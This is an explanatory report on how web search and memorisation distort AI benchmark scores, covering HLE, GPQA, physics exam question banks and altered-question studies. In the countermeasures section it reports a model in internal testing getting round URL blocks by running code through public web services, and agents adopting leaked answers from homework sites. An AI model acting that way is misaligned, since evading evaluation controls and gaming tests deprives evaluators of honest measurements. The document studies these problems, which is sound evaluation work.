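Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both benchmarks, 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so the models probably scored lower mainly because they couldn't rely on memory. Leaked answers may also have widened the gap, since BrowseComp has been online for longer and agents do find its answers.

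The researchers also say that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on the new questions. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Yet the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, so the order mostly held. BrowseComp's correlation with its Chinese counterpart was 0.87, but with only 11 models, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

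LiveBrowseComp will also become outdated, because its questions are on Hugging Face, where agents can find them, and newer models may have learned the facts they ask about. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's knowledge runs to June 2026, a month after LiveBrowseComp came out.

### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

HLE has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. Its creators wanted questions that are hard even for specialists and that nobody can answer quickly by searching the internet. That rule still allows questions whose answers take a long search to find, and an agent can run many searches on one question. In Han's tests, search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score.

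Developers often report HLE scores both with and without tools:

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

The Claude figures are from Anthropic's September card. The GPT-5.5 figures are from OpenAI's launch materials, as listed by R&D World (2026), a trade publication. Both companies have released newer models, including the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

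Fable 5.1 may gain less from looking things up because it knows more, but we can't conclude that from these numbers or treat the last column as the value of retrieval.

One problem is that the tools do more than search. In Anthropic's test, the model could search the web, fetch pages, and write and run code, which helps with calculations unrelated to retrieval. Tools other than search can make a large difference. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and work on it in a software environment.

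The gap is also a net figure. If search helps the model on 6% of the questions and misleads it on 2%, the gap is four percentage points. And since the model can draw on its training with or without search, the gap measures at best what the web adds to memory.

Token budgets also differ between reports. In the September card, Anthropic capped both conditions at a million tokens. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an unofficial summary of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview card, gives a limit of three million tokens with tools. Mythos Preview gained 7.9 points from tools and Fable 5.1 gained 4.1, but part of that difference could come from the larger budget. Scores for the same model also differ between reports. R&D World lists Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, at 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, both slightly above the September figures.

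A developer could isolate the effect of search by running HLE four times with the same budget: without tools, with code only, with search only, and with both. Anthropic's card reports only the combined effect of code and search.

### What the countermeasures miss

Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss HLE, in search results and when the model tries to open a page. This works only for sites that someone has already identified. Han and colleagues found that HLE and GPQA were already behind access controls on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some had removed the canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers keep a benchmark out of their training data. The blocking can also miss study websites. In one of Wang's examples, Tongyi found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and adopted it immediately.

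A capable model may also find a way around the blocks. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model able to open any web address it wrote could run its own code through public web services and make arbitrary web requests. Anthropic's HLE agents can now open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in search results.

Transcript review can catch leaks that blocking misses. Anthropic has Claude Opus 5 read every HLE transcript from the runs with tools and flag those where the model seems to have retrieved an answer from an HLE-specific source. Confirmed cases count as wrong. But automatic reviewers can make mistakes, and the one Wang and colleagues used caught 83% of the answer leaks that people identified on one small benchmark. Outsiders usually can't review commercial agents this way, because these agents typically return a summary and links, not the full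 record of what they searched for and read.

Marking every leaked answer wrong can also overcorrect, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. In Pang's tests, Agents-A1 got 91.6% right on the runs where it found leaks, and 46.5% on the same questions after the researchers blocked the leaks. Counting all the leaked runs as wrong would have cut its overall score to about 53%. Rerunning them with the leaks blocked gave 58.3%, which is a fairer estimate but takes more compute.

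Evaluators can avoid the live web by giving every agent the same frozen collection of documents, as LiveBrowseComp did in its blocking experiment. They can then check the collection for copies of the test, and later reruns will use the same pages. But a frozen collection leaves out much of what makes real searching difficult, such as changing search rankings and pages that fail to load. If evaluators build it around the questions, the needed evidence is also easier to find than it would be among billions of pages. Freezing the documents also doesn't prevent the model from answering from memory.

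Private questions have no public answer key, as long as they stay private. But to test a commercial model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its private test set. Search makes secrecy harder still, since an agent may type parts of a question into an outside search engine. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes or tell whether the answers are easy to find on ordinary web pages.

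## How do examiners write questions that cannot simply be looked up?

Examiners who can't block web access can still write questions on which it helps less. Physics lecturers at the Technical University of Berlin had to do this when the pandemic forced their students to take exams at home (Netzer and Mittelstädt, 2021, *Incorporating microlearning videos, online exercises and assessments into introductory physics*). If the answer to a conceptual question was easy to find online, they moved the problem to another setting. For example, they replaced the train passing through a tunnel in a well-known paradox of special relativity with an arrow flying through a pipe, so the obvious search words no longer led to the usual explanation.

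In multiple-choice questions, examiners attached a reason to each "yes" or "no" and put phrases from online explanations into the wrong options too, so a student who only matched wording could easily pick one of those. For calculations, they gave students different random numbers. Students can still share answers if the right one is always the third-highest option, because they can tell each other its rank.

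The spread of marks was similar to that of the previous three winters. But the lecturers had also filled the exam with harder questions to keep students busy and lowered the pass mark from 50% to 40%, so the marks don't show how well the rewriting worked.

The results of the family medicine study agree with those of the Berlin exam. Questions that became easier online often contained a diagnostic keyword, and many that became harder took several rounds of searching. The practical rules are to remove distinctive search terms, use an unfamiliar case, make the solver combine several facts, and then check that people who search well but have no training in the subject get the question wrong. Neither study compared the same question before and after such a rewrite, so these rules are sensible but not yet tested.

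### Rewriting a weak question

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether students understand how radiocarbon dates can mislead, and starts with this:

> What is the marine reservoir effect?

The name is an ideal search term. Any search engine will return the explanation, which is that seawater contains old carbon that has lost some of its carbon-14, so animals living in it seem older than they are. The examiner could drop the name:

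> Why do seashells look centuries too old when a laboratory dates them by carbon-14?

That is hardly better, because a student can type in the whole question. The examiner needs a case that the usual explanations don't cover:

> A woman and a goat that died on the same day are buried in one grave. The goat came from an inland farm. Carbon-14 dating gives an age of 2,300 years for the woman's bones and 2,000 years for the goat's. Both samples are clean. Why do the ages differ?

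The solver now has to realise that bones are made from food and that the woman probably ate a lot of seafood. Nothing in the question mentions the sea. A patient searcher might still find the answer, though, because archaeologists do compare human and animal bones from the same grave. So the examiner adds a step:

> The grave also holds the shells of mussels that mourners gathered that day. Carbon-14 gives an age of 2,400 years for the shells. Roughly what share of the carbon in the woman's bones came from the sea?

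The goat got no carbon from the sea, so its radiocarbon age of 2,000 years is right. The mussels got all their carbon from the sea and look 400 years too old. The woman looks 300 years too old, so about three quarters of her carbon came from the sea. The solver can look up the marine reservoir effect but still has to work out how to use each of the three ages. The drawback of this extra step is that the question now mentions mussels and the sea, which hint at the explanation.

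The examiner should then give the question and plenty of time to people who are good at searching but have never studied dating. If many of them solve it, the answer can be looked up. Specialists should try it too, because every non-specialist will also fail a question whose answer key is wrong.

### One problem in many versions

After an exam, students can post its questions online, where the next class can look them up. One remedy is to write each question as a template with blanks, a list of allowed values for each blank, and a formula for the answer. In *Unique Exams* (2021), Rusak and Yan describe using templates in a probability course at Stanford after the first take-home exam leaked within an hour. For the second exam, each of the 361 students got the same four problems with different numbers. Writing it took about twice as long as writing an ordinary exam.

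Changing the numbers in a problem can change which method students need to solve it. One of Rusak and Yan's problems asks for the approximate chance that one video has more than twice as many viewers as another. Students had learned that when each of n people watches with probability p, a bell curve approximates the number of viewers well only if np(1 − p) is above 10. With 50 people and a probability of 0.2, np(1 − p) is 8, so the intended method doesn't apply. The template allowed 420 combinations of numbers, and Rusak and Yan's program rejected 21 of them for this reason.

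A template changes only a problem's details, while isomorphic problems can also change the story. Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, trace the term to Simon and Hayes, who required every stage of one problem to match a stage of the other. That requirement is too strict for physics, where two people may solve the same problem in different ways, so researchers now usually require only that both problems need the same core concepts. Two problems that look the same to a physicist may still look different to a beginner, who is more easily swayed by the story.

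Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, also require the same solution structure. In both of their example friction problems, an object slides along the ground at constant speed while someone pulls it at an upward angle.

| | First problem | Second problem | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | A traveller drags a backpack along a road | A dog pulls a sled over ice | Contextual |
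| Friction coefficient | 0.73 | 0.59 | Structural |
| Angle of pull | 37.92° | 31.21° | Structural |
| Given | Force of 59.81 N | Mass of 10.21 kg | Structural |
| Find | Mass | Force | Structural |

Contextual changes affect only the story and wording, while structural changes affect what the solution depends on, such as the numbers, the direction of a force, or which quantity is unknown. Structural changes have to stay within limits for the problems to remain isomorphic.

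Both friction problems come down to one equation. At constant speed, the horizontal part of the pull equals the friction, and the upward part takes some weight off the ground. If μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle, the force is

F = μmg / (cos θ + μ sin θ)

The dog pulls with 50.90 N. Rearranging the equation for the first problem gives a backpack of 10.34 kg.

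If the traveller pushes the backpack from above, the push presses it into the road, so the plus sign becomes a minus. With a friction coefficient of 0.73, the bottom of the fraction reaches zero at about 54°. At any steeper angle, the backpack won't slide however hard the traveller pushes, and the formula gives a negative force. Liu and colleagues allow angles from 10° to 60°, so they need a separate check that the force is positive. They also never make the angle the unknown, because solving for it takes harder algebra.

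ChatGPT wrote the question banks from a series of prompts, which an instructor refined. It invented the stories in the questions and ran short programs to choose numbers within set limits. At least one physics lecturer reviewed each bank.

Wu and Ismaili's system turned 13 multiple-choice questions into 247 new ones without human writers. They judged 89% of these to be solvable as written, but only 59% kept the logic of the wrong options, which matters because good wrong options catch particular mistakes. In one new question, a signal is 4 units along and 7 units up from a base, and the student has to find the distance, which is √65, or about 8.06. The system offered 8 as an option but gave "none of the above" as the right answer, so a student who rounded sensibly would lose the mark.

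### Why some versions were harder

Liu and colleagues used 20 of their question banks in three midterm exams at an American university, each taken by more than 220 students. Of the 21 exam questions, 20 were drawn at random, each from a different bank. Students got 71% right on average. In 15 of the 20 banks, a statistical test found no significant difference in difficulty between versions, and the researchers call these banks homogeneous.

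That doesn't show the versions were equally hard, because only 5 to 20 students answered each one. If ten students answer each version and 71% of answers are right, chance alone gives the versions' scores a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The average standard deviation across the banks was 15 points. So chance could explain most of the spread, but the test could also miss a 20-point difference between two versions.

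Some of the versions that were unexpectedly hard have a plausible explanation. In one problem, a 250 kg boat moving at 3 metres per second coasts for 5 metres against a drag of 150 newtons, then hits an elastic net and stretches it by 2 metres before stopping. The student has to find the net's spring constant. The boat starts with 1,125 joules. Drag removes 750 joules before the net and another 300 while the net stretches, which leaves 75 for the net and gives a spring constant of 37.5 newtons per metre. A student who forgets that drag continues while the net stretches assigns 375 joules to the net and gets 187.5 newtons per metre.

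In another version, a ball rolls into a 2-metre patch of mud and hits an elastic band near the middle. The solver has to notice that the ball has rolled through only about 1 metre of mud by then. In both cases, a detail that looks like part of the story changes the calculation, so a contextual change has become a structural one. My grave question has the same weakness because it relies on the solver knowing what goats eat.

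In a bank of problems on rotating objects, students did at least 20% worse on three in which a thin ring turns about a point on its edge. The geometry made these problems harder because it requires an extra term, from the parallel-axis theorem, that is easy to forget.

The exam data show only whether answers were right or wrong, so the researchers based these explanations on the mistakes language models made on the same problems. Students may have gone wrong for other reasons. Testing the models did reveal one flaw that students had also noticed. A problem about a stunt performer who falls 15 metres onto a mat doesn't say whether the 15 metres ends at the top of the mat or at the ground, and the instructor had to clarify this during the exam.

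### Publishing the bank before the exam

Students could practise on these banks for one to three weeks before each exam, and the instructor told them that the exam would include problems from the banks. Liu and colleagues write that earlier work has shown a large enough bank can be public before an exam without losing its diagnostic value. If so, examiners would no longer need to keep questions secret, and students could take the exam at different times.

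The earlier work, *Towards actionable recommendations for exam preparation using isomorphic problem banks* (Liu, Xie and Chen, 2025), covers a bank of 44 problems about energy and springs that a physics class could use for a week before an exam. One exam question came from the bank, with new numbers. Another, about a bungee jumper, was a similar problem from outside the bank.

The researchers trained a program to predict, from students' practice records, who would get the bank question right. They measured how much each part of the record influenced the predictions. The number of problems practised had the most influence, and students who had tried ten or more did better. Whether a student had practised the exact problem in the exam made almost no difference. The researchers take this as evidence that students weren't just memorising solutions.

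That evidence is weaker than the later paper suggests. A simple comparison found a significant difference between students who got the question right and those who got it wrong in whether they had seen the identical problem. The researchers trust the program more because it analyses all the factors together. But students who practise more problems are also more likely to have met the one in the exam, so the program could attribute some of the benefit of having seen the question to the amount of practice. The sample was also small, with 159 students, only six of whom had spent a long time on the identical problem.

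The study also had no group without access to the bank, so it can't show how publishing the bank affected the question's diagnostic value. The bungee question gives some reason for concern. Only 33% of the students got it right, compared with 44% for the bank question, even though the bungee question's mathematics was slightly easier. They may have learned to solve the problems in the bank without learning much that carried over to a jumper with no ramp. The researchers say that learning from the bank can be very specific.

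Other evidence is mildly favourable. The instructor in the 2026 study reports that scores were comparable to those on similar problems in earlier exams with no published bank. Jarrah and Itani (2026), in *Impact of reusing question banks on test integrity and student learning*, studied a construction management course that drew its practice quizzes and exams from the same banks. Learning from the practice questions improved exam performance, but merely having seen a question did not. They assumed that students didn't share quiz questions, though sharing is the main way a bank leaks. They also review a Canadian study of medical students, which found that using a question three or more times in a short period put its statistical quality at risk.

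### Whether the argument works for a model

The case for publishing a question bank is that a student with a week to prepare would find it easier to learn how springs store energy than to memorise 44 solutions. But a model can memorise them easily. Liu and colleagues have put all 666 of their problems on GitHub, and a developer could train a model on the whole set many times. Yang and colleagues' experiments with reworded test questions suggest how much such training could raise a score.

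New numbers would keep the model from reciting old answers, but it could still memorise the method, as students can. The formula for the dog and the backpack, with a change of sign for pushing, solves every problem in that bank. A student who memorises it and can rearrange it doesn't need to know why an upward pull reduces friction. Adding more problems doesn't help if the same formula solves them all.

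This is less of a problem for the physics instructor, who wants students to be able to solve friction problems and is happy if they learn to by practising, so the score still measures roughly what the instructor wants. Someone testing a model usually wants to draw a broader conclusion, such as that it reasons well about physics in general. Training on the bank would raise the score without making that conclusion more likely to be true. The bungee question is more useful to an evaluator than the bank question because it shows how far the practice carries over. Neither of the physics studies trained a model on a bank, so we don't know how large the gap would be for a model.

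### GPQA

GPQA, the science question set used in earlier sections, was tested on untrained searchers more thoroughly than most exams are. Its full name includes the term "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the set was validated. Specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were working towards a PhD in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after allowing for errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent over 30 minutes per question on average and answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

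The non-experts were specialists in other fields. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the specialists tried one another's questions, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. The comparison therefore mainly reflects training in the field, more than differences in general ability.

The questions also follow the other rules. One sample question asks how far apart the energies of two short-lived quantum states must be for an observer to tell them apart. Without being prompted, the solver has to recall the uncertainty principle, which links how long a state lasts to how sharply defined its energy is, then supply a physical constant and compare the result with the options. Someone who doesn't know what to search for could easily spend half an hour on the wrong pages.

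A question that non-experts can't look up can still test knowledge rather than reasoning if it depends on a fact that only specialists know how to find. A specialist could answer such a question from memory. Li and colleagues raised small models' GPQA scores by supplying relevant knowledge, so knowledge accounts for at least some of the benchmark's difficulty.

Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 65% accuracy for experts and 34% for non-experts next to its Diamond scores, although those figures come from the full set. Selecting questions by who answered them correctly widens the gap between the two groups, so neither figure is the right human comparison for a Diamond score.

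GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when it came out in late 2023. The best result Artificial Analysis now lists is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about seven questions short of a perfect score. Vals AI stopped testing new models on GPQA because scores no longer separated them. In the final table of its *GPQA Diamond*, from September 2026, 21 models score between 91.67% and 95.45%, a range of seven or eight questions.

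Those scores don't show how much the models remember. The human check shows what people could find on the web in 2023, before the benchmark was online. The questions and answers have since been online for three years, and Han and colleagues found open copies that other users had uploaded. Vals AI prints the quantum question in full on its public page. Any model trained since the benchmark went online could have learned the answers, however hard they once were to find.

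It would also be wrong to attribute the whole rise in GPQA scores to memorisation. Epoch AI dates a big jump to OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and says GPQA wasn't really saturated until about two years after the benchmark's release. A leak alone doesn't explain why scores jumped with that kind of training. Better reasoning, wider knowledge and memorised answers could all have contributed, and the score doesn't show how much each did.

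Repeating the human check today also wouldn't show whether the answers can be looked up, because a non-expert with unrestricted web access could paste each question into a chatbot and get nearly all of them right.

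## What does a lower score on altered questions show?

Evaluators who suspect that a model has memorised a benchmark can change the questions and test it again. A lower score may show that the model was remembering the originals, depending on what the evaluators changed.

In the spear problem from the first section, the sample has a quarter of living wood's proportion of carbon-14 and half its carbon comes from a petroleum varnish, so the wood is 5,730 years old. An examiner could reword the problem, lower the proportion from a quarter to a sixteenth, or say that the varnish came from the same tree's resin. In that last case, the varnish is as old as the wood, so the solver shouldn't correct for it, and the spear is 11,460 years old.

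The table gives the expected answers from a model that recalls the old answer, one that recalls the old method (double the proportion, then count half-lives), and one that works the problem out.

| Alteration | Right answer | Remembers the answer | Remembers the method | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words, same meaning | 5,730 | 5,730, if it recognises the question | 5,730 | 5,730 |
| Same structure, new number | 17,190 | 5,730 | 17,190 | 17,190 |
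| Small change that makes the old method wrong | 11,460 | 5,730 | 5,730 | 11,460 |

Rewording a question exposes recall only when the model's memory depends on the wording. Changing the numbers exposes a remembered answer, but only the change of varnish separates a remembered method from reasoning. The particular wrong answer also matters. A model that still gives 5,730 after the number has changed is probably recalling something, while one that gives 16,000 has probably made a slip.

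The table applies only if nothing else changes. But the new version may also need harder arithmetic, be ambiguous, have an unfamiliar format or remove a shortcut. Even a model that was not trained on the original could then score lower.

### How uncertain a drop is

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and an altered version of each. It gets 80 of the originals right and 70 of the altered versions. These invented counts show what happened to each pair:

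| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model lost 14 questions and gained 4, so its score fell by 10 points. The standard error of that drop is

√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)² / 100) / 100 = 0.041

or 4.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 18 points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired answers, looks only at the 18 questions whose result changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time.

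An evaluator who had only the two totals would have to treat them as scores on unrelated sets of questions. The standard error would then be 6.1 points, and the interval for the drop would run from −2 to 22 points, which includes zero. Pairing each question with its altered version removes much of the variation between questions, because a question that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other. If results on the two versions were unrelated, we would expect about 24 losses and 14 gains, and pairing would make no difference.

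Some of the 14 losses may be unrelated to the alteration, because many models give different answers when asked the same question twice. Running the original questions twice would show how often that happens. Altering only the questions that a model first got right would exaggerate the decline, and even a model that guessed every answer would appear to get worse. In this example, the score on those questions would fall from 100% to 82.5%, and the four gains would not be counted.

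### New words

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a plain paraphrase and once with names replaced by descriptions. For example, "Franklin Roosevelt" might become "the only US president to win four elections". The models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions.

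These averages have problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%. Reddy and Karmakar think it had memorised the questions in a diffuse form. But the same model scored 93% on a set of medical questions in another study, so it is more likely that the software failed to read many of its answers.

The original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also look wrong. Every other score in the comparison corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 96, but theirs, 58.8% and 52.9%, do not. They match 10 and 9 right answers out of 17, and 17 is about the number of questions in one subject. The study's breakdown by subject implies that the six models averaged 66.0% on the originals, which would make the drop to 54.5% about 11.5 points, not 7. GPT-4o's apparent gain of 8.9 points from paraphrasing may be an error.

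Scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and the researchers link this to leaked questions. With 16 questions per subject, a drop of that size is about three questions per model. Their search for leaks found the highest rate in science and maths subjects, but maths scores fell by only 5.1 points. To support the link for law, they cite the leak rate among accounting questions.

Replacing a name with a description also makes a question harder, since the solver first has to work out who or what the description refers to. The plain paraphrases are a fairer test, but the researchers don't report that anyone checked whether GPT-4o had preserved the meaning. The study is therefore weak evidence that rewording lowers scores, and weaker evidence that memorisation causes the drop.

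Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, studied school maths problems that a model had answered correctly, at least once in ten attempts, without writing out any reasoning. Memorisation seemed especially likely in these cases. The largest of the three models they tested this way, with 32 billion weights, solved 81% of its English problems without written reasoning after they were paraphrased, and 99% with it.

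The original score was 100% only because the researchers had selected problems the model got right. The model would probably have lost some of the 19 points between 100% and 81% even if they had asked the original questions again. The 99% score is more informative. The new wording hardly mattered when the model could write out its steps.

### New numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, carried out the best-known test with new numbers. They worked mostly at Apple, and turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, into templates. Each template produced 50 versions with different names and numbers. In a second experiment, they added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. These are the scores of four of the 25 models they tested:

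| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. The researchers suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into training. But all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the versions the templates produced, nearly every model would score lower on the new ones.

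In the Apple study, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether each drop was significant by treating the original score as exact, but a score of 87 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.4 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Ivanova and colleagues in ICLR Blogposts, makes this kind of objection using the Apple study as its example, and proposes a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their drops are not significant on that test, but they dispute its assumptions. They argue that someone who really understands a school maths problem should get every version of it right, with almost no room for chance.

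That argument is about individual questions, so a natural check is to pair each original with its new versions. The Apple researchers did this for Gemma 2 9B, changing only the names, and the model sometimes failed a renamed version of a problem it had solved. Since names don't affect the arithmetic, these failures show that the model's method was sensitive to irrelevant details, but not that it had seen the original.

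Harder arithmetic could explain some of the drop when the numbers change, because the new versions have more three-digit answers, but it is probably not the main difficulty. The researchers checked the calculations that Gemma wrote down, and 98.9% were right on GSM8K, compared with 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations and one mistake makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower the score by a little over 2 points, but Gemma lost 7.9. In a later study, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), letting a program do the arithmetic did not make a model more robust on the Apple questions, and a standard way of doing this was the least robust of the methods compared.

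Liu and colleagues used a more direct check. They changed one number in each of the problems that the models had solved without written reasoning, then counted how often a model still gave the old answer. On the English problems, their largest model did so 32% of the time without written reasoning and 20% of the time with it. About 10% of the edits had failed to change the right answer, which could account for half of that 20%. The model also had ten attempts at each problem, so it had more chances to give the old answer by accident. There may be some memorisation, but the model mostly adapted to the new number.

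### Irrelevant clauses

The irrelevant clauses lowered scores much more than new numbers did. In one of the Apple problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

None of the three alterations in the first table covers adding an irrelevant clause. Such a clause doesn't change the right answer, so it would not hurt a model that recited a remembered answer. The mistake looks more like a habit learned from school maths problems, where nearly every number is meant to be used.

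Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, checked whether the extra length or the extra numbers were to blame. Apple had not released its set, so they wrote their own distracting clauses with the help of Claude Opus 4.7. They also wrote filler clauses that mentioned the same numbers in a harmless way, and others with no digits. When the models could write out their steps, two of them scored as follows:

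| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Filler without digits | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Filler with the same numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Distracting clause | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra text without digits made almost no difference. Stray numbers did some harm, but most of the drop came from what the clause said.

The researchers then looked for the error inside Llama by copying its internal state from a run with harmless filler into a run that had gone wrong, one layer at a time. This corrected the answer only if done before the model had settled which operations to carry out. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads, the components that move information between words, corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads corrected 19%, so in many of the failures the model must have been close to producing the right answer.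 Qu and Gomes conclude that the model solves these problems in an orderly series of stages, and that distraction corrupts one of them. If so, a model that fails because of an irrelevant clause may still reason, but in a way that is easily disrupted.

All of these models date from 2024. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and, for comparison, GPT-4o. Opus wrote 945 usable distracting clauses, and across all of them the drops in score resembled those Apple reported. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant. On questions with those clauses, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

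Some of the rejected clauses were faulty. In one, officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-pointers as two-pointers, which changes the total, so a model that took it into account was reading properly. But in another, the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, which most people would ignore in a question about this season.

Using a language model as the judge also makes the result partly circular. If GPT-5.5 is misled by the same clauses as the other models, it will reject exactly the ones that would have lowered their scores. A second AI judge kept 36% of the clauses, against 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two agreed only modestly. The drop disappeared whichever judge selected the clauses, which strengthens the result, but people should judge the clauses before anyone concludes that ambiguity caused the whole effect.

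Other recent work suggests that stronger models are harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven families of changes to the 100 problems behind Apple's templates, and only GPT-4o mini collapsed when the change was distracting text. School maths may now be too easy to reveal much. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models doing worse on altered olympiad-level problems, but these don't show how common such drops are.

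### Changes that make the old method wrong

An early test of this kind, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), changed the rules of familiar tasks. In base 10, 45 + 36 is 81, but in base 9, where the solver carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 82. A model that has learned how carrying works can adapt, while one that has only learned base-10 sums will tend to answer 81.

Wu and colleagues tested models on 11 such tasks, including ones on musical chords and spatial reasoning. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) lists GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 among those models, and summarises the main finding as that the models have some abstract skill but also rely on narrow procedures that transfer poorly. As the numbers in the addition task got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases.

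That gap shows the benefit of practice, but the models could have had that practice without seeing any of the test questions. Models that did better under the normal rules usually did better under the changed ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. These models are more than three years old, so we can't infer much about current models from the size of the gaps.

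*MATH-Perturb* (2025) made two kinds of change to difficult competition-style problems. Simple changes leave the old solution method intact, while hard ones make it fail. Suppose the original problem is to find the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11. The expression equals (x − 3)² + 2, so the answer is 2. Changing 11 to 14 gives 5 by the same method. Requiring x to be at least 5 in the original problem gives 6, because x can no longer be 3. A model that uses the old method and ignores this condition will still answer 2.

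The benchmark's creators say that the hard versions require more difficult problem-solving skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that they are more complex. Someone who had never seen the originals would therefore probably do worse on the hard versions too. A lower score alone doesn't show how much of the drop comes from reusing the old method and how much from the harder problem. In the example, the share of wrong answers that equal 2 would help to separate these two causes.

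### When the right option disappears

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, the set based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the question text unchanged. A clinician checked each altered question, and the team kept the 68 for which the new option was correct.

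| Model | Original, right out of 68 | Altered, right out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Four of the six models lost more than a quarter of the marks. The two trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost least. Bedi and colleagues report that every drop was significant on a paired test, but they don't give the number of gains and losses. This matters for DeepSeek-R1 because six losses and no gains would happen by chance about 3% of the time, while seven losses and one gain, the same net drop, would happen about 7% of the time. All the published confidence limits are multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from a different number of questions.

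The altered questions set a different task, although the researchers argue that a model that reasons should score the same on them because the medicine has not changed. A candidate can answer the original question by choosing the best option without being sure that it is right, but has to reject every treatment or diagnosis offered in the altered one, including any that a reasonable doctor might defend.

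It is also unclear whether memorisation would lower scores on these questions. A model that remembered that the answer was "reassurance" would notice that this option was missing, and could correctly choose "None of the other answers". But if a model had learned that such options are rarely right, it would avoid this one even on questions it had never seen. So the drops show that these models depended on having the usual options, but not that they had memorised MedQA.

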